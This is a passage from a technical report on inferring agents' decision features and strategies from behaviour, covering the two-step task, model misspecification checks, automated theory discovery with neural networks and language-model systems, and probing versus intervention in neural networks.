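Psychologists have encountered this problem in the two-step task, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011 to test whether people plan. On each trial, a person first chooses between actions A and B. Action A usually leads to situation a and action B to situation b, but on 30% of trials the reverse happens, which researchers call a rare transition. The person then makes a second choice, which may earn a reward. The chances of a reward change gradually over time, so people have to keep learning.

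The task was meant to separate two ways of learning. A model-free learner strengthens whatever action came before a reward, without considering how the action led to it. A model-based learner, or planner, knows which situation each action usually leads to and uses the value of that situation to value the action. Suppose a person chooses A, lands in b through a rare transition and gets a reward. The model-free learner becomes more likely to repeat A. The planner raises its estimate of b's value and switches to B, which usually leads to b.

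Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits*, simulated agents that behave like planners without planning. One of them, the reward-as-cue agent, uses the end of the last trial as a signal for what to do next. It distinguishes four cases (reward or no reward, in a or in b) and learns by the model-free method which action works best after each. It ends up choosing A after a reward in a or a failure in b, and B after a reward in b or a failure in a. On the question of whether to repeat the last action, this gives exactly the planner's pattern:

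| Last trial | Model-free learner | Planner | Reward-as-cue agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare transition, reward | Repeat | Switch | Switch |
| Common transition, no reward | Switch | Switch | Switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | Switch | Repeat | Repeat |

The entries show only which way each trial pushes the agent, because all three agents also choose with some noise. The reward-as-cue agent learns by the same method as the ordinary model-free learner, but its representation distinguishes situations that the experimenter had treated as one. Akam and colleagues stress that an experimenter can't assume that the agent divides up a task as the experimenter did.

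Looking further back distinguishes the reward-as-cue agent, whose choice depends only on the last trial, from a planner, whose choices depend on several earlier trials. This test doesn't work on the researchers' other imitator, the latent-state agent, which assumes that one of the two situations is currently better and keeps a running estimate of which. In their simplified version of the task, the better situation gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the worse one with probability 0.2, so a reward in situation a multiplies the odds that a is better by 4, and a failure there divides them by 4. The agent also allows for a small chance that the two have swapped since the last trial. It then follows a fixed rule, choosing action A if a is probably better and action B otherwise. It never works out where an action will lead, but its choices depend on past trials in much the same way as a planner's,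 and it earned about as many rewards.

Fitting separated the latent-state agent from the planner once both were among the candidates, because each agent's choices were more probable under the correct model than under any other. An experiment in which A suddenly began to lead mostly to b would also tell them apart. A planner that knew about the change would switch actions at once, while the latent-state agent would keep following its old rule.

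Even the ordinary model-free learner can produce the planner's signature if the experimenter changes the task. In the simplified version, common transitions happen 80% of the time. An agent that picks the better action gets a common transition and a reward on 64% of trials, compared with 16% for the worse action. The better action also produces more trials with a rare transition and no reward, 16% against 4%. A planner tends to repeat its action after both kinds of trial. The model-free learner does too, but only because it tends to pick the better action when it already strongly prefers it. Adding a term to the analysis for whether the agent chose the better action removed the false signature. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, also found that quite small changes to the task could make a model-free agent look like a planner.

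### Planners with the wrong idea of the task

Studies using the two-step task had consistently concluded that healthy adults combine model-free and model-based learning. Researchers usually fitted a hybrid of the two, with a weight from 0 (purely model-free) to 1 (purely model-based). By considering only these mixtures, they assumed that anyone who planned understood the task correctly.

Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, showed that a planner who misunderstands the task can appear to mix model-based and model-free learning. They were studying habits when they found effects of reward that neither kind of learning could explain (*Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task*). Suspecting that people had misunderstood the task, they rewrote the instructions as a story that gave a reason for rare transitions. With the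 new instructions, the evidence of model-free learning disappeared.

An earlier poster, Feher da Silva and Hare's *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task* (2018), describes simulated planners with mistaken beliefs. One type learned quickly after a common transition, with a learning rate of 0.8, and slowly after a rare one, with a rate of 0.2. A reward after a common transition made this agent much more likely to repeat its last action, while a reward after a rare transition made it only slightly less likely to. On average, rewards made it more likely to repeat its action, as they would a model-free learner. Another type believed that choosing a certain symbol at the first step was unlucky and halved the value of whatever came next. The standard analyses classified both types as hybrids, although neither used any model-free learning.

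The poster also compares the fitted weights of people who received different instructions. The median was 0.39 for the 17 people in Daw and colleagues' original study and 0.27 for 206 people in a later one. With instructions about magic carpets or spaceships, the medians were 0.76 and 0.79.

These figures don't prove that the people in the earlier studies were confused planners. The groups with story instructions had only 21 and 24 members, and a good story might lead people to plan when they would otherwise have relied on habit. The spaceship task, in which different pictures could have the same meaning, provides more direct evidence. A model-free learner should be more likely to repeat a rewarded choice when it sees the same picture again, but rewards affected people's choices about as much when the picture changed and the meaning stayed the same. So at least some of what looked like model-free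 learning probably came from a mistaken model of the task. Hare and Feher da Silva concluded that people use a wide variety of learning models, and that sorting them into two types is too simple.

### Using the noise estimate as a warning

The fitted β was the only clue that the size-using agent's real feature was missing from the candidates. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) based a method on this clue in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. In their experiments, the agent is a person and the analyst is a robot, which has to infer what the person cares about from how they guide its arm.

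The robot's candidates assign a cost to every path the arm could take. The cost is a weighted sum of features such as the cup's distance from the table, and the person is more likely to choose a path if it has a low cost:

P(path) ∝ exp(−β · [θ₁·Φ₁(path) + θ₂·Φ₂(path) + …])

Here each Φ is a feature and each θ is its weight. Researchers usually fix β in advance, so the robot must treat every demonstration as evidence for some set of weights, even if no set fits well. Bobu and colleagues instead had the robot estimate β along with the weights. If one set of weights explains the person's behaviour well, that set gets a high probability and a high β. If none does, β is low for all of them, and the robot can ask for clarification or ignore the demonstration. As in the four-in-a-row model, the weights and the noise can offset each other exactly, so the researchers fixed the overall size of the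 weights to make values of β comparable.

In one experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's model had three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right weights on these features. When people tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a distance the model did not include, confidence was low for every set of weights.

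The method failed when the people guiding the arm started in a different position. They again tried to keep the cup away from their bodies, but some of their paths also avoided the laptop. From one of these paths, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Other people's paths did not avoid the laptop, and combining all 12 demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence, although it still favoured that explanation. As with size and colour, a missing feature is hard to detect if it usually agrees with one that the analyst has included.

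Confidence can also be low when the robot already has the relevant feature. The robot measured distance from the table by adding up the distance at every point on the path, so the best path went straight down and then along the tabletop. Most people lowered the cup gradually. A single demonstration of this kind looked noisy, and it took all 12 demonstrations to identify the feature clearly.

An earlier version of the method, which Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) described in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, dealt with people who push a moving robot to correct it. The robot compares the push with the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the features it knows about:

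β = k / [2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

Here u is the person's push, u* is the smallest equivalent push, and k is the number of directions in which a push can act. Suppose a person pushes a robot with 3 units of force sideways, away from their body, and 1 unit downwards. If the robot represents only height, a downward push of 1 unit would have been enough. With k = 2, β is 2/[2 × (10 − 1)], or about 0.11, so the push is weak evidence that the person was correcting the robot's height. If the sideways force had been 0.3 units, β would have been about 11.

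In a test with 12 more people, this method reduced errors when the robot lacked the relevant feature and made no significant difference when the robot had it. Participants noticed fewer unwanted changes in the robot's behaviour but did not rate it as better at completing the task, which is unsurprising because the method stops the robot from learning the wrong thing but can't supply the missing feature. Bobu and colleagues also warn that a richer set of candidates makes the problem harder to detect, since some candidate will explain almost any single demonstration. The analyst then needs many varied demonstrations, so that no one candidate can explain them all.

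### Testing whether noise hides a pattern

High fitted noise may mean that the candidate is missing a feature, or that the agent is choosing at random. Fitting a much more flexible model to the same choices can help tell which. If that model captures a pattern in what was fitted as noise under the simpler candidate, the candidate was missing something.

Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, did this with the Horizon Task, in which people choose between two slot machines that pay different amounts on average. The experimenter dictates the first four choices, and the person then makes either one free choice or six. Trying the less familiar machine is more useful with six free choices, because the person can use what they learn in later choices. The standard model predicts the first free choice from the difference in average payouts so far, a bonus for the less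 familiar machine and a bias towards one side, plus noise. The fitted noise is consistently higher when people have six free choices, which psychologists have interpreted as deliberate random exploration.

The researchers combined data from 1,392 people and nearly 170,000 games, and trained several types of neural network to predict the first free choice. They reasoned that if the extra noise was really an undiscovered pattern, the networks should narrow the difference in predictability between the two conditions. The table gives the percentage of choices predicted correctly, averaged over the networks, with gaps calculated from unrounded figures.

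| Method | One free choice | Six free choices | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, same parameters for everyone | 80.7 | 73.2 | 7.5 |
| Networks, not told who was playing | 81.1 | 73.1 | 8.0 |
| Standard model, fitted to each person | 79.9 | 73.7 | 6.1 |
| Networks, told who was playing | 81.9 | 75.9 | 6.0 |
| Networks, with information from earlier games | 78.4 | 73.0 | 5.4 |
| Standard model, each person's first game only | 88.1 | 76.7 | 11.3 |
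| Networks, each person's first game only | 82.8 | 75.3 | 7.5 |

Networks given each player's identity fitted the choices considerably better than the standard model, so the standard model had missed some patterns. But those patterns were about equally common in both conditions, and the gap between the conditions hardly changed. For first games, the networks were less accurate than the standard model in both conditions, probably because one game from each person was too little data. The gap did narrow for these games, which Luo and colleagues cite as a sign that the networks had recovered some of the missing structure, but the lower accuracies don't support this.

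Luo and colleagues concluded that the standard model's simplicity can't fully explain the extra noise, and that random exploration is substantially random. They add that the remaining gap does not prove this on its own, because a network can find patterns only in what the experimenters recorded. Unrecorded factors, such as where people looked, how much they fidgeted and how bored they were, could also have influenced their choices.

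The size-using agent shows how serious this limitation can be. A flexible network that received only the colours and shapes of the objects would predict 68% of the agent's choices on conflict trials, the same as the colour candidate, and the rest would look random. With the full images, it could learn to use size and predict 80%. An analyst can often record everything an AI agent saw, which makes the test more informative than it is with people. Any choices the network still failed to predict would then have to be due to the agent's memory, randomness in its choice of actions, or too little data for the network to learn the pattern.

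### Inferring goals with the wrong choice rule

A hypothesis space can contain the right features and still be wrong about how the agent turns them into choices. This is a particular concern in inverse reinforcement learning, where inferring a reward function from a policy requires a behavioural model, an assumption about how the agent's rewards lead to its actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes partial identifiability, where several reward functions may be compatible with the same policy even if the behavioural model is right, from misspecification, where the model is wrong and the inferred rewards may be wrong as a result.

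Inferring the behavioural model and the rewards together would not solve the problem, because different combinations of the two can produce the same behaviour. Suppose an agent picks red objects 80% of the time. It might like red and usually get what it wants, dislike red and be systematically bad at getting what it wants, or want nothing and have a built-in tendency to pick red. In the softmax rule, the first two cases could be a red value of +1 with β = 1.39 and a red value of −1 with β = −1.39, which lead to the same choices.

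Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that a preference for simple explanations can't solve this problem. An analyst might look for the simplest combination of a reward function and a decision procedure that would produce the observed policy. But absurd combinations, such as one in which the agent perfectly pursues the opposite of its goals, are about as simple as any combination that fits. The analyst therefore needs an assumption that doesn't come from the observed behaviour, for example that the agent is reasonably good at getting what it wants.

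In all three explanations of the agent that picks red objects, its choices depend on colour, so this result weakens claims about features less than claims about goals. But a wrong behavioural model can also make an agent appear to use a feature that it ignores. Suppose an agent chooses equally often between a red object one step away and a blue object three steps away. If the analyst assumes that each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%, they will infer that the blue object is worth 1/0.9² = 1.23 times as much to the agent as the red one. If they assume a reduction of 50%, they will infer that it is worth four times as much. If delay actually makes no difference to the agent, the two objects are worth the same and colour is irrelevant. Swapping the objects' positions would reveal the mistake, since an agent that preferred blue would then choose it much more often.

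Skalse and Abate analysed three common behavioural models. In one, the agent always acts optimally; in another, it follows a softmax rule based on long-term rewards; and in the third, it balances reward against keeping its actions varied. For each model, they derived the exact conditions under which an agent can depart from it without making the inferred rewards wrong. In an earlier paper, they had concluded that even very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. They also cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues in which more accurate behavioural models reduced the errors. An analyst who isn't sure how an agent weighs delay or risk should therefore repeat the fit under several assumptions and trust only the conclusions that hold under all of them.

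### Checking for a missing candidate

An analyst can look for signs of misspecification before accepting the winning candidate. The first checks below need only the existing record.

Analysts usually start with predictive simulation. They run the winning candidate with its fitted parameters, as if it were the agent, and compare its behaviour with the real record. Wilson and Collins give an example in which an agent had to learn which of three actions to take after each of three signals. A "blind" agent couldn't see the signals and learned only which action was rewarded most often. They fitted a model that used the signals to the blind agent's choices. By likelihood, it fitted them even better than it fitted the choices of an agent that could see the signals, because the blind agent's choices were less noisy. But when they simulated the fitted model, it learned the task much better than the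 blind agent had.

The simulation has to run freely, without access to the real agent's earlier choices. Wilson and Collins describe a case from Stefano Palminteri and colleagues in which the best-fitting candidate tended to repeat its recent choices. It predicted each choice fairly well when given the real choices that came before. But because it ignored rewards, it couldn't adapt in a free simulation when the better option became the worse one.

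Predictive simulation can miss any pattern that the analyst doesn't think to compare. For example, the colour candidate picks the red object on 68% of conflict trials, as the size-using agent does. In the two-step task, the hybrid model looked adequate in many studies, but Feher da Silva and Hare found a substantial mismatch between its simulated choices and people's choices when they examined the effects of the previous four trials.

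In residual analysis, the analyst sorts the trials by a property the candidate ignores and checks whether the candidate's predictions are equally good in each group. In a typical record of 100 conflict trials, the red object is larger on 80 and smaller on 20. The colour candidate predicts about 54 red choices in the larger group and 14 in the smaller one, but the agent makes 64 and 4. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The analyst can only run this check after recording size or at least keeping the images. Testing many properties will produce some false alarms, and if large objects also tend to be bright, the errors will correlate with brightness as well as size.

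Comparing a candidate with a noise ceiling can reveal that a feature is missing even if the analyst has no idea what it is. The candidate's likelihood alone can't do this, because the analyst can't tell how high it could go without knowing how random the agent is. The analyst can estimate the ceiling by showing the agent every image twice. The size-using agent makes the same choice both times with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A colour-user that picked red on 68% of trials would repeat its choice with probability 0.68² + 0.32² ≈ 0.56. The higher figure shows that something about the images besides colour affects the agent's choices. If the agent is equally consistent on every image, the best possible model would predict 80% of its choices, well above the colour candidate's 68%. An agent that always takes its most preferred action has a ceiling of 100%, so any noise in the fitted candidate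 must be due to misspecification.

This check requires an agent that has no memory or that the analyst can return to the same state. Luo and colleagues note that in an earlier experiment, which repeated identical Horizon Task games, people's experiences in other games could still have changed their choices. A candidate can also reach the ceiling with the wrong feature. If the red object were larger on every trial, the colour candidate would predict the agent's choices as well as any model could.

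The last check is a recovery test with the true candidate left out. The analyst simulates an agent that uses size, fits only colour and shape, and runs the other checks on the result to see how often they would catch the error. With 100 images shown twice and a threshold that gives a false alarm 5% of the time, the repetition check would catch it in about four experiments out of five. With 200 images, it would do so more than 95% of the time.

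In simulations of the two-step task, Akam and colleagues fitted every type of agent to every other type's choices. The planner model fitted the latent-state agent better than either of the ordinary model-free models did. A study that compared only those three models would therefore have classified the latent-state agent, which follows a fixed rule, as a planner. But an analyst can only simulate an alternative they have thought of, and researchers had been using the two-step task for four years before Akam and colleagues published this one.

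## Using neural networks and automated search to propose candidates

An analyst who can't think of the right candidate might have software look for it. Researchers have fitted flexible neural networks to the choices and studied what the networks learned, searched through many short computer programs for ones that predict the choices, and used language models to propose theories and design experiments to test them. All three methods have produced candidates that nobody had written down before, but each searches within limits that the analyst sets.

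### Very small recurrent networks

A recurrent network carries information from one trial to the next in its hidden units, so it can imitate an agent that learns. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) fits networks with only one to four units to the choices of individual animals. On each trial, the network receives the animal's last action, the situation that followed and the reward, then updates its units and gives a probability for each possible next action. Fitting adjusts the network's parameters to maximise the likelihood of the animal's choices, as with any other candidate. A network with one or two units has 40 to 80 parameters, compared with 2 to 10 for a typical hand-written model of these tasks, so the paper tests every model on trials not used to fit it.

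The networks predicted the animals' choices better than over 30 hand-written models did, although sometimes only slightly. Two units were enough to model monkeys in a task where the better of two actions changes without warning. Modelling mice in a more complicated version of the two-step task required four units.

An analyst can understand a one-unit network from a single graph. The horizontal axis shows the log-odds of choosing action A over action B, and the vertical axis shows how much one more trial changes them. A model-free learner and a Bayesian agent produce different graphs. The Bayesian agent estimates the probability that each action is currently the better one. When choosing A brings no reward, it treats the failure as evidence for B, while the model-free learner moves towards indifference. One monkey's graph looked much more like the model-free learner's.

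The two-unit network fitted to a monkey's choices also showed a pattern missing from the existing models. After an unrewarded choice, the value of the chosen action drifted towards the value of the other action instead of towards zero. The researchers added this drift to an ordinary reinforcement-learning model, and the resulting candidate predicted the monkey's choices almost as well as the network did.

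In recovery tests on simulated learners, the best network predicted choices as well as the true model and had the same number of stored variables. The networks are more flexible than hand-written models but require more data, needing 500 to 3,000 trials per animal to outperform them. Ji-An and colleagues reduced this to 350 in one task by training a large network on data from all the animals, then training a small one to imitate its predictions for a single animal.

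They also applied the graphs to a recurrent network trained to earn rewards in the two-step task. Its graph looked more like that of a Bayesian agent that tracks which situation is better, similar to the latent-state agent in the previous section, than a planner's, although earlier researchers had concluded that networks of this kind plan. But the same log-odds was sometimes followed by different changes, so the network must have been storing something besides its current preference. The researchers could see this because they had the network's exact action probabilities, which a log of its choices would not contain.

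### Penalising memory

Larger networks are harder to interpret because they spread information across many units. Miller, Eckstein and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs*, addressed this by making it costly for a network to remember anything. Their network has five stored variables, each updated by its own small subnetwork. Every variable, and every input to a subnetwork, passes through a bottleneck that multiplies the value z by a learned number m and adds random noise with variance v. The cost of the bottleneck on each time step is

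½ · (m²z² + v − 1 − ln v)

With m = 0 and v = 1, the penalty is zero and the output is pure noise, which carries no information. Passing on a value of 1 with m = 1 and v = 0.01 incurs a penalty of about 2.3 nats. Training minimises the prediction error plus a weight times the total penalty, so the network keeps a variable only if it reduces the prediction error by more than its weighted penalty.

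The researchers tested the method on 500,000 choices from each of two simulated agents. The first agent kept a running value for each of two actions and updated only the value of the action it had just taken. The fitted network kept two variables that followed the same rule. The second agent tracked its average reward and used it to adjust a preference between the actions. The network fitted to this agent also kept two variables. As in the agent, one depended only on reward, and the other depended on the choice, the reward and the first variable.

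For real rats, the number of variables depended on the penalty's weight. With a weight of 0.03, the network fitted to one rat kept a single variable that combined seeking rewards with repeating past choices. With a weight of 0.01, it added a slower variable for repetition, and with 0.003, a third, very slow variable that changed how the other two were updated. Across 20 rats, networks with a weight of 0.003 predicted choices about as well as the best hand-written model, and those with a weight of 0.001 did slightly better. An analyst can use predictive accuracy to choose the weight, but saying that a rat tracks three things is still a claim about the best trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. *Disentangling Interpretable Cognitive Variables That Support Human Generalization* extends the method to a more complex task in which people must discover a hidden structure.

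### Is the fitted hidden state the agent's own?

These stored variables may not match the contents of the agent's memory, because different ways of storing the same information can produce the same choices, as with the equivalent hidden layers described earlier. The first simulated agent stored two action values and chose according to the difference between them. Another agent could store the sum and difference of those values instead and make exactly the same choices. It would need the sum as well to update the difference after a choice, whereas each separate value can be updated without the other. Miller and colleagues' method penalises that extra input, so it would tend to return two separate values for both agents, which would be wrong for the second.

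The other simulated agent illustrates a related problem. As its equations are written, it stores three numbers: its average reward and a preference for each of the two actions. One preference is always the negative of the other, so two variables are enough to reproduce the agent's behaviour, and the network found two. This method therefore estimates how many variables the behaviour requires, but the agent may store more.

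Miller and colleagues say that the recovered model is a hypothesis, with no guarantee that it matches the brain's mechanism. There is some evidence that fitted networks can resemble what they imitate. In *Setting up for failure*, Radmard (2025) trained recurrent networks to reproduce the full range of responses in a cognitive task, including characteristic errors. The networks' internal dynamics correctly predicted qualitative features of earlier recordings from macaques' brains. Networks fitted to only a few summaries of behaviour, or trained to perform the task as well as possible, did not predict these features. Errors therefore seem to carry useful information about the mechanism, although many different networks could share the same qualitative features. Jain (2025) fits disentangled networks to dopamine measurements as well as behaviour, so the method no longer relies on behaviour alone.

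### Predicting actions without telling agents apart

A fitted network can also predict actions well without capturing what distinguishes one agent from another. In *Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior*, Kang and Narasimhan (2026) studied records of many episodes, each produced by a single unknown policy. They trained several models to summarise each episode as an embedding, a list of 64 numbers, and to predict actions from it. The training data did not include labels showing which policy produced each episode. The researchers then tested whether a linear classifier could identify the policy from the embedding.

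The table gives results for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using the largest dataset. The models were tested in kinds of situations they were not trained on.

| Model | Median squared error in actions (lower is better) | Accuracy at identifying the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.313 | 0.76 |
| History encoder with a state-to-action network | 0.387 | 0.62 |
| History encoder with a diffusion model | 0.995 | 0.50 |
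| Fitted embedding (the new method) | 0.398 | 1.00 |

The model with the lowest action-prediction error identified the policy about three-quarters of the time, while another with a larger error identified it every time. These are averages over only two training runs, and the errors varied considerably between runs. But the pattern also appeared on the smallest dataset, where the diffusion model's error was more than five times that of the best model and its embeddings still separated the policies perfectly.

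Kang and Narasimhan attribute the difference to shortcuts. The first three models calculated the embedding from the 16 most recent states and actions. A race car's steering angle is usually close to what it was a moment earlier, whoever is driving, so a model can use recent actions to predict the next one without learning how the driver responds to the track. The new method searches for the embedding that best explains the whole episode, using a network whose only other input is the current state, so the embedding has to describe how actions depend on states.

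The new method is not always better than the variational autoencoder. When the researchers swapped the training and test situations, its accuracy on Hopper fell to 0.74, about the same as the autoencoder's 0.72. It was also worse at telling chess players apart. Even perfect separation would show only that the policies differ, not which features each one uses. An analyst who wants to identify features should therefore test feature recovery directly, since a method that predicts actions well may still fail at other tasks.

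### Searching over programs

A short program is easier to interpret than a network because a person can read it. In program search, software writes many candidate programs, scores them on how well they predict the recorded choices, modifies the best ones and repeats. Each program takes the history of choices and rewards and returns a probability for each action. In 2025, Pablo Samuel Castro and colleagues adapted FunSearch, a system that uses a language model to make the modifications. They applied it to records of humans, rats and fruit flies choosing between rewarded options, and for each species it found programs that predicted choices better than the best existing models.

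The language model makes the search practical, because random changes to a program mostly produce nonsense. It also makes the search try some programs much sooner than others, depending on what the model learned in training. Two systems from 2026 use language models for more of the process, including designing the experiments. Their developers tested whether the systems could recover strategies that the language models were unlikely to suggest.

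### Auto-Psych

*Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* presents Auto-Psych, which works in two nested loops. The outer loop chooses the stimuli expected to give the most information about which current model is right, then collects responses. In the inner loop, one language-model agent writes eight statistics intended to expose mismatches between the best model and the data. Other agents see the mismatches and propose six new models, each written first in plain English and then as a program. This repeats for up to five rounds.

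The developers applied Auto-Psych to three tasks: judging which of two sequences of coin flips looks more random, working out which object a speaker means, and guessing which numbers belong to a set after seeing a few examples. In the recovery tests, where they hid one published model from the system, Auto-Psych's best models consistently matched the hidden model's predictions across all possible stimuli more closely than any remaining published model did.

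Descriptions of those published models might have been in the language model's training data, so for the coin-flip task the developers invented four "alien" models that no psychologist would propose. Each used a different feature to rate a sequence as more random: more heads, fewer heads, a large imbalance between heads and tails, or long runs of the same outcome. Auto-Psych generally recovered these models more accurately than the published ones, although the developers ran each test only once. They suggest the alien models may have been easier to find because they were simpler.

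That explanation is plausible, since each alien model depends on something easy to count. Imbalance and repetition also appear in existing theories of randomness, where they make a sequence look less random. The test shows that Auto-Psych can overcome a strong expectation about the direction of an effect, but not whether it could find a feature that is hard to put into words, such as the green-channel signal that may have guided the maze agents.

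With human participants, Auto-Psych found models that predicted choices better than the published ones in all three tasks, but separate runs on the same task produced different theories. In the coin-flip task, the weakest of the three winning models beat the best published model by 4,354 AIC points but trailed the strongest by 985. An analyst who had stopped after the run that produced the weakest model would have improved greatly on the published model but missed a much better theory.

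### AutoCog

*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoCog, a system that always keeps two competing theories. For each theory, a language-model agent proposes an experiment in which that theory should do better than the other, and the system checks by simulation that the experiment could distinguish them. After collecting the data, it revises or replaces the weaker theory and starts another cycle. To compare each theory with the data, AutoCog simulates it with many parameter values from a permitted range instead of fitting parameters to the choices.

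The task was to choose the better of two products using ratings from several experts, whose accuracy is known. The researchers tested whether AutoCog could recover three standard strategies:

- Take-the-best follows the most accurate expert who rates the products differently.
- Tallying counts the favourable ratings for each product.
- Weighted-additive adds up the favourable ratings, weighting each by the expert's accuracy.

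Suppose four experts are right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. If only the first favours product A and the other three favour B, take-the-best chooses A. Tallying chooses B by three to one, and weighted-additive chooses it by 2.1 to 0.9. If the first two experts favour A and the last two favour B, tallying produces a tie, while weighted-additive chooses A by 1.7 to 1.3.

In each test, AutoCog started with two theories other than the true one and ran for five cycles. The researchers also added noise by replacing some choices with coin tosses. They measured the mean squared difference between the choice proportions predicted by the recovered theory and those predicted by the true one. A language model rated how similar the two mechanisms were, where 1 meant the same decision rule and 0.5 meant a recognisable variant.

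| Choices replaced by coin tosses | Error in predicted proportions | Similarity of mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.013 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.011 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 0.029 | 0.53 |

The starting theories had an error of 0.066, so the recovered theories were much closer to the truth. Without noise, the better of the two theories from each run had an error of only 0.0025. Prediction clearly worsened only at the highest noise level, where some theories described little more than random choice. The similarity ratings fell as soon as noise was added, although the first drop was small and could be due to chance. Even without noise, theories that predicted choices well often had a somewhat different mechanism from the true one.

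The researchers then tried six non-standard strategies without noise. AutoCog did well on alternating between the options (error 0.003), repeating the same option (0.005) and choosing at random (0.014), and less well on a contrarian strategy called take-the-worst (0.065). For each of these four, it found the exact mechanism in at least two of three runs. Its errors were much higher for following a single expert (0.14) and for another contrarian strategy, anti-majority (0.21), and it needed 20 cycles to find theories that behaved like these two strategies. Predicting 50% every time would give an error of 0.25 for a strategy that always made the same choice between the same two products.

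The single-expert agent uses one feature and ignores the rest. Its strategy takes one line of code, yet the system took longer to find something like it than to find more elaborate strategies from the psychological literature. Jagadish and colleagues interpret the extra cycles as a bias towards standard theories that data can overcome. An analyst with a real agent wouldn't know whether five cycles had been enough.

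### What the analyst still supplies

A recurrent network's form limits the rules it can represent. Ji-An and colleagues warn that their units' update equation may be too restrictive for more complex behaviour. A programming language can express almost any rule, but it makes some much easier to write than others. For the task about speakers' meanings, Auto-Psych wrote its theories in a language designed for modelling people who reason about one another's reasoning, and its winning theory was a model of that kind. AutoCog's theories all had to use a softmax choice rule with occasional random choices.

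The analyst also decides how to treat complexity. Auto-Psych's instructions generally forbid theories that blend several heuristics, which would discourage it from proposing the mixture of colour and shape. Its agents may, however, add one component at a time when refining a theory, and the winning theories still became complicated. One theory of speakers' meanings included a term for whether a picture was in colour or monochrome, although none of the pictures was monochrome and so the data contained no evidence about that feature. Auto-Psych's developers discovered that the term was unnecessary only when they removed the theory's parts one by one.

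A language model's prior is harder to inspect than a list of candidates. Auto-Psych's developers worry that if scientists rely on the same models for theories, they will all miss the same alternatives, so agreement between systems is weaker evidence than it seems. One theory that AutoCog found from human choices closely resembled a model that another language-model system had already found. The researchers rule out copying because the earlier model became public after the training cutoff of AutoCog's language model, but the two language models could still favour the same theories.

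The choice of input variables also limits which candidates a method can propose, as it did for the flexible networks in the Horizon Task. The small recurrent networks receive only the action, situation and reward that the researchers chose to record. Auto-Psych has an advantage here because its agents receive the raw sequences of coin flips and have to invent their own features.

The range of permitted experiments also affects which theories the search can find. When the experts' ratings could only be 0 or 1, AutoCog found a theory about how people weight the experts. After the researchers allowed larger ratings, it found that people respond less to a difference between high ratings than to an equal difference between low ones. It could not have found this in the first version, because 0 and 1 give only one difference to measure. In a follow-up study with new participants, 58% of choices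 favoured the option with the advantage at the low end of the scale. However, the second version also produced a rival theory with the same error of 0.018, in which people treat each rating as either good enough or not. The follow-up compared the winning theory directly with the three standard strategies, but not with that rival.

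## Comparing behavioural inferences with recordings from inside the agent

A candidate can predict an agent's choices well and still work differently from the agent, as some of the theories AutoCog recovered did. If the agent is a neural network, anyone who has its weights can check for this by reading its activations, changing them and running the network again. Researchers have done this with several agents that play board games and puzzles, where it is fairly clear what good play requires.

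### Probing and intervention

Probing tests whether activations contain information about a property. A researcher records a layer's activations h for many inputs, labels each input with the property y, and trains a simple classifier to predict y from h. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the form of a linear probe as

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where training sets W and b, and g turns the result into a prediction. Researchers keep probes simple because a powerful one might learn to work out the property for itself, a risk that *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes. If a linear probe fails, the layer may still hold the information in a form that no linear formula can extract.

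Intervention tests whether the network uses the information. The researcher changes the activations and observes whether the agent's behaviour changes as expected.

The colour-choosing agent from the first section shows why both are necessary. Its layer holds one number for the red object's side and another for the circle's side, but its output stage ignores the second. A probe could predict either object's side perfectly. Flipping the first number changes the probability of picking the left-hand object from 0.8 to 0.2 or the reverse, while flipping the second has no effect. Behavioural fitting and intervention both show that the agent uses colour, but an analyst who relied on probes alone would conclude that it also uses shape. In real networks, unused information may be left over from earlier processing.

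A probe can even give the right answer by reading the wrong activations. If the red object was also the circle in every image used to train the probe, the number for shape predicts the red object's side just as well as the number for colour. A probe for colour might then read the number for shape, and changing that number would not affect the agent's choices.

Experiments have found similar mismatches in trained networks. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a language model's activations into components and compared those that a probe relied on with those that most affected the model's choice between "true" and "false". Changing the components that mattered only to the probe altered the probe's prediction but not the model's behaviour. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that probes fitted by ordinary least squares, with no penalty on large weights, predicted their target but picked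 directions that did not work for interventions. In a toy transformer, this happened even when the probe's training data covered every possible input. The paper recommends choosing the penalty by how well interventions along the probe's direction work, rather than by the probe's accuracy.

### AlphaZero on four-in-a-row

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learns board games by playing against itself. For each position, its network produces a value v, which estimates who will win, and a move prior p, which gives each move a probability. (Researchers usually call the prior the "policy", but in this report that word means the rule behind the agent's final choices.) A tree search uses both outputs to examine possible continuations and produces a new set of move probabilities, π. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, give the quantity that training minimises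 as

(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The first term trains the value to predict the result, the second trains the prior to imitate the search, and the third penalises large weights θ.

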